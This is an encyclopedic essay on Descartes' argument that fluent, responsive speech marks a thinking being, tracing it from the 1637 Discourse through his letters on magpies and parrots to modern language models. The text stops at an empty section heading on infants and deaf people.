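# Descartes' language test: the argument that speech marks a thinking being, from 1637 to language models

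## Machines, bodies and souls in Descartes' time

Descartes' language test is an argument about how to tell a thinking being from a machine. René Descartes (1596–1650), a French philosopher and mathematician, published it in 1637 in the *Discourse on the Method*. He accepted that a machine could pronounce words, but argued that no machine could arrange them to respond to the meaning of whatever anyone said in its presence, as even the dullest human being can. He took such speech as a sure sign of a rational soul, the immaterial thing that thinks, which he believed God had joined to the human body and to no animal or machine. He also proposed an action test, based on whether a thing acts well in all the situations of life.

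Philosophers have argued over the test ever since. Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes, asked in 1668 how far speech could prove that other people think. The physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie replied in 1747 that a human being is a machine too. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by written conversation. Computer programs now converse on almost any subject, so it matters exactly what Descartes claimed. His claim depends on what he thought machines, bodies and souls were.

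### The mechanical philosophy

In the *Discourse* Descartes only summarised the science behind the test. He had worked it out between 1629 and 1633 in *The World* and the *Treatise on Man*, two parts of a single work in French. He withheld the work after the Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo for teaching that the earth moves, because it made the same claim. The French text of both parts appeared in Paris in 1664, fourteen years after his death. The first readers of the language test therefore had his conclusions about what a body can do without a soul, but not most of the reasoning behind them.

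The work is a classic of the mechanical philosophy, the view that natural things behave as they do because of the shape, size and motion of their parts, which act on one another by contact. Gary Hatfield, in *Animals* (2008), describes the older explanations that this philosophy rejected. Followers of Aristotle, who dominated the universities, held that a lump of earth moves towards the centre of the universe by its own nature, as if towards a goal. They explained living things by souls of different grades. A plant had a vegetative soul, which accounted for nutrition, growth and reproduction. An animal's sensitive soul added sensation and movement, and the human rational soul added reason and free choice. Descartes kept only the rational soul, so he had to explain everything that plants and animals do by contact between moving bits of matter.

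As Hatfield reads him, Descartes claimed that his physical explanations were simpler and easier to understand than those that relied on the older souls, not that his physics refuted those souls. He left the refutation to a separate philosophical argument that matter has no properties except extension in space and what follows from it. Even so, he sometimes writes as though the question were settled.

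"Machine" also has three possible meanings in Descartes, according to Michael Wheeler's *God's Machines* (2008). It can mean any material system that runs by blind physical causes, in which case the whole physical universe is a machine. It can mean such a system that can also work well or badly, as a clock can. Most narrowly, it can mean a system of the second kind made of parts that each serve a limited range of tasks. Wheeler places human and animal bodies under this narrowest meaning. He adds that Descartes knew of nothing that could work well or badly without being made of such parts, but thought such a thing conceivable. So a limit on machines in the narrowest sense need not apply to all material systems.

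### Hunger in a body without a soul

Descartes begins the *Treatise on Man* by supposing that God builds a statue out of earth and makes it as like us as possible, with all the parts it needs to walk, eat and breathe. He leaves the soul out at first. The question is how much the statue would do without one.

The heart supplies the power by heating the blood. The blood's finest and fastest particles travel straight up to the brain, where they pass through holes too narrow for the coarser ones. In *Treatise on the Human Being* (George MacDonald Ross's translation of the same work), Descartes calls these particles "animal spirits". Despite the name, they are matter, something like a very fine wind or a very pure flame. They collect in the cavities of the brain and leave by pores that open into the nerves. Each nerve is a tube containing a bundle of threads that connects a sense organ to the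 brain.

In the French text of *Traité de l'Homme*, Descartes explains how hunger moves the body. He says the stomach contains fluids that dissolve food much as nitric acid dissolves metal. When the fluids run out of food, they act on the stomach itself and shake the threads of its nerves harder than usual. The threads pull on the brain and open pores there. Spirits flow through the pores and down the tubes to the muscles, which swell and shorten, moving the body.

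When Descartes' machine has no food in view and no memory to guide it, the spirits reach a spot where several pores lead equally well to all the nerves used for searching, and only small inequalities among the spirits determine which way they flow. If the strongest current flows one way and a moment later the opposite way, the machine moves like a person hesitating. Once it has found a meal, the juice of the food thickens its blood, the blood produces fewer spirits, and the machine falls asleep more easily. It does all this without feeling hunger. Descartes adds that if a soul is joined to the machine, the shaking of the same threads will give that soul the idea of hunger.

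Hatfield, in *The Passions of the soul and Descartes's machine psychology* (2007), describes this as a feedback loop in which each movement changes what reaches the senses, which changes the flow of spirits, which changes the next movement. Descartes was guessing at the mechanism. He admitted that no sense could detect some of the parts he had assumed, and he defended them as few, simple and of a common kind. His guesses were wrong in detail, though Wheeler points out that electrical and chemical signals could carry out much the same scheme of control.

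Descartes also explained memory by the flow of spirits through pores. If the pores that correspond to a forehead, two eyes, a nose and a mouth have often opened together, then the sight of the eyes and nose alone will open the rest. He thought that this kind of linkage explained training. In a letter that Hatfield quotes, he wrote that a dog whipped five or six times to the sound of a violin will howl and run off the next time it hears one. The flow of spirits reshapes the channels it runs through, so the body's past changes its later responses. For this reason, Wheeler warns against picturing the Cartesian body as a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each possible input with a ready-made output. Descartes says that a machine acts from the "disposition of its organs", meaning the arrangement of parts that makes it give a particular response to a particular cause. This allows for an arrangement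 that changes with use.

### What Descartes kept for the soul

At the end of the *Treatise*, Descartes lists what his statue can do. It digests food, grows, breathes, wakes and sleeps, and its heart beats. Its organs take in light, sound, smell, taste and heat, its brain stores traces of them, and its limbs move in ways that suit both the objects around it and the traces in its memory. It has passions, such as fear, hunger or joy, to the extent that these are movements of the heart, blood and spirits. Descartes concludes that all of this follows from the arrangement of its organs, just as a clock's movements follow from its weights and wheels.

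Descartes also rejected the older view that a soul is what makes a body alive. In *The Passions of the Soul* (1649) he compared a living body to a watch in working order with its spring wound, and a dead body to the same watch broken.

Much of what looks like feeling is also mechanical. When fire burns the statue's hand, spirits rush into the nerves that pull back the arm and turn the eyes towards the flame. Others go to the nerves that bring tears, wrinkle the forehead and, as Descartes puts it, dispose the voice to cry out. A machine can therefore produce a cry of pain, and Descartes does not count the cry as evidence of thought. In Hatfield's reconstruction, the sight of a bear sets the legs running by way of the brain alone, and the same disturbance causes the feeling of fear, whose function is to incline the will towards what the body has already started to do.

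For Descartes, feeling, understanding, judging and willing all belong to the soul. He sharply separated mind, which thinks and takes up no space, from matter, which takes up space and cannot think, and held that the two have no property in common. Philosophers call this position dualism. He nevertheless believed that mind and body act on each other in a living person. In the *Treatise*, he compared the rational soul in the brain to the keeper of a set of fountains, who stands where all the pipes meet and can start, stop or redirect the water.

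This division gives the language test high stakes. An Aristotelian who met a cleverly talking bird could credit it with a somewhat better animal soul, but Descartes did not recognize lesser souls. On his account, anything that thinks has an immaterial mind that would survive the death of its body, so a thinking parrot would have an immortal mind. Hatfield doubts that Descartes ever showed why God could not have made simpler minds that feel but do not reason. Some scholars believe that Descartes allowed animals a kind of sensation, but Hatfield, like most, reads him as denying it.

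One sentence in the *Treatise* is hard to reconcile with the later test. Descartes writes that the soulless machine can, through its memory, come to imitate all the movements that real people make. Speaking is a movement of the tongue and lips, so taken literally the sentence implies that the machine could also hold a conversation. Hatfield reads it as an exaggeration, since a few years later Descartes denied that machines could do this. The *Treatise* does not settle the point, because it breaks off just where the description of the rational soul should begin.

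### Clocks, fountains and talking heads

Readers in the 1630s already knew self-moving machines such as mills and church organs, and the rich also knew clocks and mechanical animals. These were costly marvels, Wheeler notes, so to call the body a machine was to praise it. Descartes' favourite comparison was with the grottoes in the royal gardens, where running water moved mechanical figures. A visitor who approached a bathing Diana stepped on tiles that made her hide among the reeds. If he followed her, a Neptune came forward and threatened him with a trident, and if he went another way, a sea monster squirted water in his face. Descartes compared these visitors, who set off the figures without meaning to, to objects acting on the senses. He wrote that water could also make such machines play instruments or "pronounce a few words" (*prononcer quelques paroles*).

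Stories of machines that could hold a conversation, rather than just say a few words, were much older. Jessica Riskin traces several in *"You Are My Friend"* (2024). The best known concerned Albert the Great, a thirteenth-century friar and philosopher. In a fifteenth-century commentator's version, Albert spent thirty years building a metal man that answered his hardest questions, and his student Thomas Aquinas smashed it because he was sick of its chatter. In *Don Quixote*, the knight is captivated by a bronze head that seems to answer people's questions, but a hidden man supplies the answers.

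Educated opinion was already sceptical of talking statues before Descartes wrote, though for a different reason. In 1625 the French physician and librarian Gabriel Naudé dismissed the story of Albert's statue because a statue lacks the muscles, lungs and epiglottis needed for articulate sound. Martín del Río, a Spanish writer on magic, also demanded life, breath and vocal organs, but he added that a speaker needs some power of reasoning to answer questions. Descartes dropped the objection about physical equipment and relied entirely on something close to del Río's point about reasoning. This was shrewd, because inventors built such equipment in the next century. Jacques Vaucanson made a mechanical flute player with working lips and lungs, and Wolfgang von Kempelen made a machine that spoke.

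### Talk and what lies behind it

These cases raise three separate questions. The first is whether a thing talks, which anyone can tell by listening. The second is what makes it talk, which we can learn only by finding out how it works inside or whether a hidden person is speaking for it. The third is how good a sign of thought its talking is, which depends on what besides thought could have produced the talk.

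The bronze head in *Don Quixote* answers questions, and a listener who concluded that a thinking being was responsible would have been wrong only about where that being was. A garden figure that pronounces a few words when water reaches it gives no reason to suppose that it thinks. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a harder case, a machine whose makers had stored in advance a sensible reply to anything a judge might ask, so that its talk would match a human adult's. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2024) reports that most philosophers would not call this machine intelligent, because it only looks things up. One can therefore agree with Descartes that talk like ours normally comes from thought but deny that it must. One can also agree that no arrangement of pipes and threads could converse while rejecting his view that the missing ingredient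 is a soul.

The newest talking machines are language models, computer programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words; GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, breaks "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". A model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, it predicts the next token at each point in passages from books, articles, websites and computer code, and a training procedure shifts the numbers slightly to make the correct token more probable. Llama 2, a model from 2023, has 70 billion such numbers and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The finished model takes in some text and gives a probability for every token that might follow. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to build sentences. Developers usually train the model further, on sample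 conversations and on judgements of its replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing a document. A model can repeat passages it has memorised, but Millière and Buckner argue that it can also blend patterns from its training text into sentences that nobody has written before.

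## The talking machine in the Discourse on the Method, 1637

Both tests come near the end of Part V of Descartes' *Discourse on the Method*, after a long account of the heart and a summary of the treatise he had withheld. He writes that anyone who knows how many movements a craftsman can get out of a few parts will find it easy to regard the body as a machine, one made by God and therefore far better arranged than anything people can build. He then asks how we could tell such machines from the living things they resemble, and gives different answers for apes and people.

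Descartes argues that if a machine had the organs and outward shape of an ape, we would have no means of knowing that its nature differed from an ape's. In his view it would not differ, since an ape is already a machine. But if a machine looked like a human body and imitated our actions as closely as was practically possible, we would still have two very certain means (*deux moyens très certains*) of recognising that it was not a real human being. Even if its face, walk and voice were perfect, an observer could tell from its words and actions alone, without opening it up.

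### What the machine can say

Descartes first describes the language test by the purpose of words, saying that the machine could never put words or other signs together as we do to declare our thoughts to others. Massey, whose translation appears beside the French in *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*, calls this the "intuitive uncritical" version. It is of little use to an observer, who cannot see whether a thought lies behind the words. The phrase "or other signs" shows that the test does not require a voice, so a written exchange would do just as well. Descartes goes on to mention people born deaf, who invent signs to make themselves understood.

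The next sentence contains a version that an observer can apply. Descartes begins it by granting that we can easily conceive of a machine that utters words, and even some words that suit (*à propos*) the physical actions that cause a change in its organs. If you touch it in one place, it asks what you want to say to it, and if you touch it in another, it cries out that you are hurting it. The first remark invites conversation, though the machine could not keep one up. This requires only the physiology of the *Treatise on Man*, with the spirits moving the tongue instead of the arm.

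Descartes then denies that the machine could arrange words in different ways "pour répondre au sens de tout ce qui se dira en sa présence" (to respond to the meaning of everything said in its presence). This denial is narrower than it first looks, and most of the later argument about the test depends on how readers interpret it.

One condition is that the machine must arrange words *diversement*, in various ways, so a stock of ready-made sentences would not be enough, however apt each one was. Another is that it must respond *au sens*, to the meaning. A spoken remark reaches the ear as moving air, which can pull on a thread much as a finger can, so Descartes had no reason to deny that a machine could respond to the sound of a question. But questions that sound quite different, such as "Are you hungry?" and "Shall I fetch you some bread?", can call for much the same answer. The reply "Yes,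 both of them" always sounds the same, but its meaning depends on the question before it.

Descartes says that a machine could not reply to the sense (*sens*) of everything (*tout*) said in its presence, which leaves open that it could answer a great many questions. Translators have not always kept *tout*. One English version of the *Discourse* omits both words and requires the machine only to reply appositely "to what is said in its presence", which a machine with a dozen good answers might seem to do. *Descartes's Language Test and Ape Language Research* (Sankey, 2010) clearly contrasts the machine's responses to a fixed set of cues with a human speaker's ability to respond to an endless variety of remarks.

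Descartes writes that we can conceive of the first machine but not the second. The reason he gives a few lines later supports a weaker claim, that such a machine is "morally impossible", which usually means impossible for all practical purposes. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, applies the weaker phrase to the language test as well. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) observes that large language models appear to do what Descartes called inconceivable.

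### The dullest of men

Descartes ends the sentence by saying that the machine cannot do what even the dullest of men (*les hommes les plus hébétés*) can do. He could have demanded something difficult, such as a proof in geometry or a speech in court, so this low standard may seem odd.

Descartes tests for speech rather than cleverness because skill at one task is no sign of reason. A clock made of wheels and springs measures time better than we do with all our judgement, so a test of cleverness would let some machines pass. Failure would also be hard to interpret, since a thing that failed might be thinking slowly or badly. Descartes holds that talking takes very little reason, so he concludes that something with the organs for speech or signs that still cannot converse has no reason at all.

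The low standard applies only to the quality of the answers. A dull man asked about the moons of Jupiter may reply that he has never heard of them, which is a good response to the sense of the question. He can respond this well on any subject and without warning, and the machine supposedly cannot. A machine that lectured brilliantly on astronomy but had nothing to say about dinner would fail.

Descartes claims that no human being, not even a mad one, is too stupid to put words together and make his thoughts understood. This is too strong, since infants cannot do it. Lex Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, considers a similar objection and thinks it a good one. He suggests that Descartes might reply by judging each species by its ablest members. Some human beings converse, so we may credit an infant with the same nature. That would answer the objection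 about infants, but it is hard to see how it would apply to a machine that is the only one of its kind.

### The action test

The second way to expose a machine is to watch what it does. It might do several things as well as any of us, or better, but it would inevitably fail at others. Descartes thinks these failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its organs and without understanding.

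He argues that reason is a "universal instrument" that can serve in all sorts of situations, while organs need a particular disposition for each particular action. He concludes that it is morally impossible for one machine to contain enough different organs to act in every situation in life as our reason makes us act.

It follows that doing something better than we do is not evidence of a mind, an argument Descartes makes about animals a little further on. Some animals show more skill than we do in certain actions but none in many others. If their skill came from a mind, they would have more reason than any of us and would do everything better. They do not, so he concludes that nature acts in them through the arrangement of their organs, as it does in the clock.

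Newman suggests applying the test by first supposing that some impressive behaviour comes from reason. Because reason is adaptable, the creature should also cope with related situations, as long as its body allows it. One then changes the situation, and if the creature keeps failing, the supposition was probably wrong.

Newman illustrates this with a wasp that D. E. Wooldridge described in a 1963 book. The *Sphex* wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to the burrow where she will lay her eggs, leaves it on the threshold and goes inside to check that all is well. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and goes in to check again, although the undisturbed routine looks like sensible planning. An experimenter once moved the cricket forty times, and each time the wasp repeated the inspection instead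 of pulling the cricket straight in.

People, like the wasp, are good at some things and bad at others, and Descartes does not say how uneven a performance must be before it counts against the performer. The wasp is an easy case. Her behaviour is suspicious because she fails at something so close to what she does well. She can drag a cricket into a burrow and inspect the burrow, yet she cannot avoid repeating an inspection she has just made. A surgeon's inability to swim is not suspicious in this way, because swimming has little to do with surgery.

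### The argument in five steps

The reasoning behind the language test can be set out as follows.

1. People, even the dullest, can answer whatever anyone says to them.
2. A machine needs a separate disposition of its organs for each response.
3. No machine can hold enough dispositions to answer everything that people can answer.
4. So no machine can converse as people do.
5. So whatever converses has reason, and reason is not mechanical.

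Descartes never lays the argument out like this. Premise 1 comes from the language test. Premises 2 and 3 come from the action test, which concerns actions in general, so they apply to conversation only if speaking counts as an action.

Step 5 also goes further than step 4 allows. If no machine can converse, then a thing that converses is not a machine. To conclude that it has reason, Descartes must assume that only a mechanism or reason could produce speech. He could assume this fairly easily because he had already rejected the lesser souls that his opponents believed in. To conclude that reason is not mechanical, he must also rule out that some unfamiliar arrangement of matter could do what reason does. For this he relies on a separate claim, that the rational soul cannot come from the power of matter and that God must create it specially. He writes that he had shown this in the withheld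 treatise, but the surviving text does not contain the proof.

Newman doubts that Descartes meant to assert even step 4. On his reading, Descartes limited how a machine can produce words, but not how convincing they might be. A machine cannot speak *in order to* declare a thought, because it has no thoughts or purposes of its own, but a sufficiently complicated one might still produce the same sentences. The tests would then detect any machine whose repertoire ran out, while a better machine might never be detected. Newman points to the *Treatise*, where Descartes allows that a machine made by God could have more kinds of movement than he can imagine.

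This would spare Descartes an embarrassing mistake, but it does not fit the *Discourse* very well. Descartes writes that we should *always* have two very certain means of telling machines from people, and that the machine would *infallibly* fail at something. He does not describe means that work only on badly made machines. Newman's claim that the tests of 1637 are for exposing machines is better supported. In the *Discourse*, Descartes explains what failure proves. In a letter of 1646, he said more plainly what success would prove, naming words and other signs as the only outward actions that can assure us of a soul.

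### How many dispositions?

Descartes gives no figures for premise 3, but a simple example can illustrate it. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 1,000^10, or 10^30, strings of exactly ten words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but if one in 10^18 makes sense, a trillion (10^12) remarks remain. That is about as many as one would get by choosing from sixteen usable words at each place.

A person who heard a new remark every five seconds, for sixteen hours a day, would hear about 340 million in eighty years, or roughly one in 3,000 of the total. No builder could guess in advance which ones would come up, so the machine would have to be ready for all of them.

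A trillion dispositions would be enough only for a machine that answered each remark in isolation. The right reply to "Why not?" depends on what came before it. If each reply depends on the present remark and the previous one, the machine has to distinguish 10^12 × 10^12 cases, so by premise 2 it needs 10^24 dispositions. If each reply depends on two earlier remarks as well as the present one, it needs 10^36. In general, if there are N sensible remarks and each reply depends on the present one and the k before it, the machine needs N^(k+1) dispositions.

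If 10^24 dispositions were packed into a litre, a little less than the space inside a human skull, each would have a cubic nanometre, which is room for about a hundred atoms. A whole human body could not hold 10^36 dispositions even at one atom each, because it contains fewer than 10^28 atoms.

The proportion of strings that make sense is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. If only one string in 10^24 made sense, there would be a million remarks and only 10^12 pairs of them. But in longer conversations, where a reply can depend on five earlier remarks as well as the present one, a million remarks again lead to 10^36 cases.

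So if every response needs its own part, premise 3 looks secure as a claim about what anyone could build, but it does not show that such a machine is impossible in principle. Newman points out that Descartes did not believe in atoms, and so is unlikely to have underestimated how small a machine's parts could be. If there are no smallest parts, God could always make the dispositions smaller.

Premise 2 is much weaker. Blaise Pascal built an adding machine in the 1640s, a few years after the *Discourse*. A six-dial version correctly adds any two whole numbers whose total is less than a million. That is about 500 billion different sums, and a modest set of wheels handles them all. The machine needs no separate wheel for 217 plus 468, because the same wheels give different answers when turned by different amounts.

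In his physics, Descartes explained the variety of colours, sounds and smells by differences in the motion of one kind of matter. Newman infers from this that Descartes would have known how sequences of a few kinds of input can lead to an indefinite variety of outputs.

Whether the adding machine refutes premise 2 therefore depends on what Descartes meant by a "particular action". It does if every sum is a separate action. If adding is a single action, premise 2 may still be true, but the figure of 10^24 is then irrelevant. One would instead have to count the *kinds* of thing a person does in conversation, and nobody knows how many there are or whether they are too many for a machine. The general-purpose computer later made this objection much more serious.

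### What kind of machine

Wheeler distinguishes three kinds of machine, each narrower than the last. A type-a machine is any material system, a type-b machine is a material system that can work well or badly, and a type-c machine is a type-b machine with only special-purpose parts.

Wheeler takes the talking machine of the *Discourse* to be type-c, like the human body in the *Treatise*. Each of its parts would then handle a limited range of tasks, and "a particular disposition for each particular action" would mean something like one mechanism for each kind of job. This is the more generous reading of premise 2, and it allows for the adding machine.

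It also means that the machine need not be a rigid lookup table, which for Wheeler is only the simplest type-c machine. Since Descartes modelled bodies and machines on each other, his talking machine should be allowed whatever a body can do without a soul, including memory and some adjustment to experience within each kind of task.

Abramson instead reads Descartes as believing that a machine without reason must always give the same response to the same stimulus. On this reading, once built, the machine can behave suitably only in a fixed, finite number of circumstances, and it can never acquire a new disposition.

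The *Treatise* contradicts him on the first of these points. The dog that learns to run from a violin responds in a new way to an old stimulus, without using reason. It has also acquired a disposition it was not born with.

Still, this sort of learning would not help a talking machine much. The dog needs five or six whippings to connect one sound with one response. A machine that learned each remark separately, at the impossible rate of one per second, would need about 32,000 years to learn a trillion. To avoid this, it would have to learn something from one remark that helped it with others it had never heard. The linked pores that complete a half-seen face do something a little like this, but Descartes never asks how far such a mechanism could go with words.

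The type-c reading also affects step 5. Premises 2 and 3 concern type-c machines, so step 4 can establish only that no type-c machine converses. On Wheeler's reading, Descartes thought a machine could conceivably be type-b without being type-c. Such a machine might converse and still be wholly material, and the argument in Part V does not exclude it.

One might also defend the machine by claiming less for human reason. Wheeler notes that Descartes's phrase "in all kinds of situations" is ambiguous. Strictly, a universal instrument should work in any situation. But in ordinary English, someone in "all kinds of trouble" is in several sorts of trouble, and the French, *toutes sortes de rencontres*, can have the same looser sense. Perhaps human reason is just a large collection of special skills with gaps between them, which a type-c machine could have too.

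Wheeler does not think this is enough. People move quickly from one kind of situation to another, and something has to select the right skill each time. If a neighbour mentions during a conversation about the price of grain that his wife has died, the listener stops talking about grain. A machine might have one mechanism for discussing prices and another for offering condolences, but it would still need a way to switch between them at the right moment. Adding more skills would make this selection harder. If a further, general mechanism makes the selection, it begins to look like the universal instrument that the collection of skills was supposed to replace.

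### One test or two

Descartes numbers his two means, which suggests that he proposed two tests. Bernard Williams reads him as identifying two separate human abilities that machines lack: the ability to keep producing new and suitable speech, and the ability to adapt one's behaviour to almost any situation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* also lists a language-test argument and an action-test argument, and *Descartes on the Animal Within, and the Animals Without* (2020) treats animals' lack of language and their lack of general intelligence as distinct claims.

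Wheeler thinks that Descartes' two tests, one of language and one of action, are really a single test, because talking suitably about anything is a special case of acting suitably in any situation. His evidence is that Descartes explains the limits of machines only once, after introducing the second test, and does not mention speech there. Abramson comes close to this view when he describes the second test as like the first, with physical tasks in place of verbal ones.

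Newman also raises the possibility that the action test depends on the language test. If even a little reason is enough for speech, then a creature that cannot speak presumably has no reason at all, and whatever it does better than us must have some other cause. This would explain why Descartes spends so little time on particular feats of animal skill.

Wheeler seems right about the explanation. Without the passage on organs and dispositions, the language test would be a bare assertion, and steps 2 and 3 would be unsupported. But an observer can still check speech and action separately, and the results could differ. Conversation is a good sample of what a person can deal with because people can talk about any situation in life. But someone who talks sensibly about mending a roof may be unable to mend one, and the same could be true of a machine.

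Descartes did not discuss a machine that passed one test and failed the other. If the tests are meant to expose machines, one clear failure is enough, so a fluent talker that was helpless in other situations would count as a machine. But anyone who took fluent speech alone as proof of reason would have to conclude the opposite. In 1637 this conflict was only hypothetical. Descartes's actual test cases were animals, and in the next sentence he claims that the same two tests also distinguish human beings from beasts.

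## Magpies, parrots and the language of beasts, 1646 to 1739

Michel de Montaigne was a well-known opponent of the claim that speech separates people from beasts. In *Apology for Raymond Sebond*, an essay of the 1580s, he argued that animals reason and talk, and that only human vanity makes us deny it. Descartes names him in a letter of 1646, where he applies the language test to trained animals and uses several of Montaigne's examples to argue the opposite.

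### Montaigne's animals

Montaigne asks how anyone could know what goes on inside an animal. When he plays with his cat, he says, she may be amusing herself with him more than he is with her. People and animals fail to understand each other, but he sees no reason to attribute this to a defect in the animals, since we do not understand Basques either. He recalls seeing men who had come by sea from distant countries, whom the French took for brutes because they were silent, knew no French and did not bow in the French manner.

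Montaigne's positive case rests on the rule that we should infer like faculties from like effects. A swallow picks one corner of a house out of a thousand and softens her clay with water before she builds. People need judgement to do such things, so Montaigne credits the swallow with it too. He borrows another example from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, in which a dog following a trail comes to a place where three roads meet. It sniffs along two of them, finds nothing, and runs down the third without sniffing, as if it had worked out that no other road was left.

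Montaigne also counts it as speech when animals use their voices to complain, rejoice, call for help and court each other. He infers that animals without voices communicate by other means, because they work together. He compares them with deaf people, some of whom he had seen argue and tell stories by signs so well that they lacked nothing. He also thinks that magpies and parrots could not learn words so readily unless they had some ability to reason. In a story he takes from Plutarch, a magpie in a Roman barber's shop heard some trumpeters and stayed silent through the following day. Then she reproduced the whole performance with its stops and changes, and Montaigne concludes that she had been practising in her head.

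Much of this is hearsay, and some of it is absurd, such as the story that elephants pray to the rising sun. Descartes attacked the rule rather than the stories.

### The letter to Newcastle

Descartes wrote to William Cavendish, Marquess of Newcastle, an English royalist in exile and a noted trainer of horses, on 23 November 1646. In the letter, which appears in *Selected Correspondence of Descartes* (2013), he begins with things that people do without thinking. He writes that we often walk and eat without paying attention, and that when we fall, we put out our hands to protect our heads, even if we have resolved not to. He had heard that sleepwalkers sometimes swim across flooded rivers in which they would drown if awake.

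Descartes claims that animals imitate or surpass us only in actions of this kind. If he is right, Montaigne's rule fails, because the same action can come from thought on one occasion and from the body alone on another. Descartes says that swallows arriving in spring work like clocks. The comparison is more convincing for their arrival than for their nests. Clocks keep time, but no clock of the 1640s could inspect a house and choose a corner of it.

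Descartes then says that outward actions reveal a soul when they are words or other signs that concern whatever subject comes up and do not express any passion. He writes "other signs" to include deaf people. He requires the signs to concern the subject at hand to exclude parrots without excluding the mad. By ruling out expressions of passion, he excludes cries of joy or sadness and everything that animals learn by training.

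Translators disagree about how the signs must relate to the subject. The 2013 version reads "having reference to something", while the one in Appalachian State University's *Descartes on the significance of language* reads "relevant to particular topics". A man who is asked the time and replies with the price of hay has referred to something, but his answer is not relevant. Mad people can satisfy either version. A man who refuses a chair because he believes he is made of glass and might break has still understood the offer and answered it. Descartes says that the speech of the mad concerns particular topics even though it does not follow reason, so the language test does not require a speaker to be sensible or correct.

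A magpie taught to say hello to its mistress when it sees her coming is harder to exclude, because the greeting is well timed and addressed to the right person. It fits the occasion better than much of what the mad say. Descartes argues that if the bird has always received a titbit for saying the word, the word comes to express its hope of eating. The same mechanism makes a dog run from a violin if it has been whipped to the sound of one. Descartes also explains the tricks of dogs, horses and monkeys as expressions of fear, hope or joy that require no thought.

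### Why passions do not count

Descartes says that thought accompanies the movements that go with passions in human beings because we have the power of thinking. But these movements do not depend on thought, since they often happen against our will, as a frightened person may tremble while trying to keep still. The same movements could therefore occur in an animal, and even more violently, without any thought.

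This is a reasonable ground for ignoring a scream. It is less clear how to treat words, because much human talk also expresses passions. On Descartes' account of the magpie, a hungry man who asks for bread has said no more than the bird has. But the man can also ask when the baker opens, mention that his brother is hungry too, or pretend that he has already eaten. So the exclusion works only if we consider everything a speaker can say, rather than one remark at a time.

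It is also easy to abuse. Almost any signal an animal makes has some connection with food, danger, mating or company, so a Cartesian can always say that it expresses a passion. A fair test would give an animal the opportunity and some reason to signal about something that did not feed, frighten or please it. Descartes claims that nobody has ever known an animal to make other animals understand anything unrelated to its passions. He does not say how anyone had checked, which would be hard to do without being able to interpret the animals' signals.

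In another respect, the 1646 definition is too generous. In the *Discourse*, Descartes required a speaker to respond to everything said in its presence, but he left this out of the letter. The *Discourse* also describes a machine that asks what you want to say when you touch it in a certain place. Its words suit the touch and express no obvious passion, so it satisfies the later definition unless a touch does not count as a subject. Yet Descartes invented this machine as an example of something that does not think. He probably took the wider requirement for granted, and anyone using the letter to decide what counts as speech would need to add this requirement.

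### Henry More's objections

The Cambridge philosopher Henry More admired nearly everything Descartes had written, but not his view of animals. In his first letter to Descartes, dated 11 December 1648 and printed in *Henrici Mori Epistolae Quatuor ad Renatum Des-Cartes*, More calls this view the most abhorrent of all Descartes' doctrines. He compares animals to defendants a judge condemned because they cannot speak up for themselves.

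More asks how a parrot could imitate our voices if it did not hear them. Descartes had said that parrots do not understand the words they repeat, but More replies that they may understand their own wishes well enough, since they use the words to ask their masters for food. He also describes a hungry dog that has stolen something and then hides and creeps about with its nose to the ground, as if it knew what it had done and expected a beating.

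The begging parrot is the same case as the magpie, but the two men explain the behaviour differently. More thinks a bird that regularly gets food by speaking must believe that it is asking for food, while Descartes thinks training has attached a sound to an appetite. If the bird uses words only to get food, it is hard to think of an observation that would decide between them.

In his reply of 5 February 1649, Descartes called the belief that animals think the prejudice we are most used to from childhood. He argued that we see that animals' organs and movements resemble ours, and because we suppose that one soul both moves our bodies and thinks, we assume that animals have a similar soul. But he had come to distinguish two causes of our movements, the mind and the machinery of the body. He said he could easily explain all the cunning of dogs and foxes by the machinery alone, and concluded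 that nobody can prove that animals think.

He then admits that he does not believe anyone can prove that animals do not think, because "the human mind does not reach into their hearts". He can only argue that they probably do not. He points out that in convulsions our bodies move violently without our willing it, and that if human craftsmen can build moving automata, nature should be able to make much better ones. His main reason is that no animal has ever used real speech. He calls such speech "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body".

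In the *Discourse*, Descartes had been much bolder, claiming that animals' failure to talk proves they have no reason at all. Henry More noticed how much the new position left open. In his second letter, dated 5 March 1649, he said that if Descartes published his mechanical explanation of animal behaviour and it succeeded, More would accept that nobody could prove that animals have souls. Even then, as Descartes himself had said, nobody would have proved that they lack souls.

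### What silence proves

The admission to More exposes a gap in the argument. Even if speech is a certain sign of thought, a creature that does not speak may still think, just as hot charcoal may burn with hardly any smoke.

Descartes knew a story about creatures of this kind, which think but never speak. On 1 November 1646, three weeks before the letter to Newcastle, he complained to the diplomat Pierre Chanut about the trouble his books had brought him. He joked that he would have been better off with the wisdom that "savages" reportedly ascribed to monkeys, which could speak but kept quiet so that nobody would make them work.

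Descartes' argument from animals' silence also needs the premise that a creature with thoughts would express them. He gives several reasons to believe this. Talking requires very little reason, so even a feeble mind should manage it. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words, so they do not lack the organs for speech. Dogs and other animals already express their passions to us, and he thinks they would also express their thoughts if they had any. Some horses and dogs learn much better than others of their kind, yet even the best have never learned to speak.

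How much these reasons achieve depends on the probability, *p*, that a thinking species would stay silent. If we begin with even odds that dogs think, and assume that dogs without thought would certainly not speak, then learning that no dog has ever spoken lowers the probability that dogs think from 1/2 to *p*/(1 + *p*). If only one thinking species in a hundred would stay silent, the result is about 1 per cent, and Descartes is nearly right to speak of proof. If half of them would, it is 33 per cent. If nine out of ten would, it is 47 per cent, barely below the even odds we started with.

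Nobody in the seventeenth century could estimate *p*. The only creatures Descartes knew to think were human beings, and human beings talk. However many of them he observed, they were all one species, so their behavior was weak evidence of what a thinking dog would do. Observing more silent dogs would not help much either, since whatever kept one thinking dog from speaking would probably keep the others from speaking too.

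### Infants and deaf people

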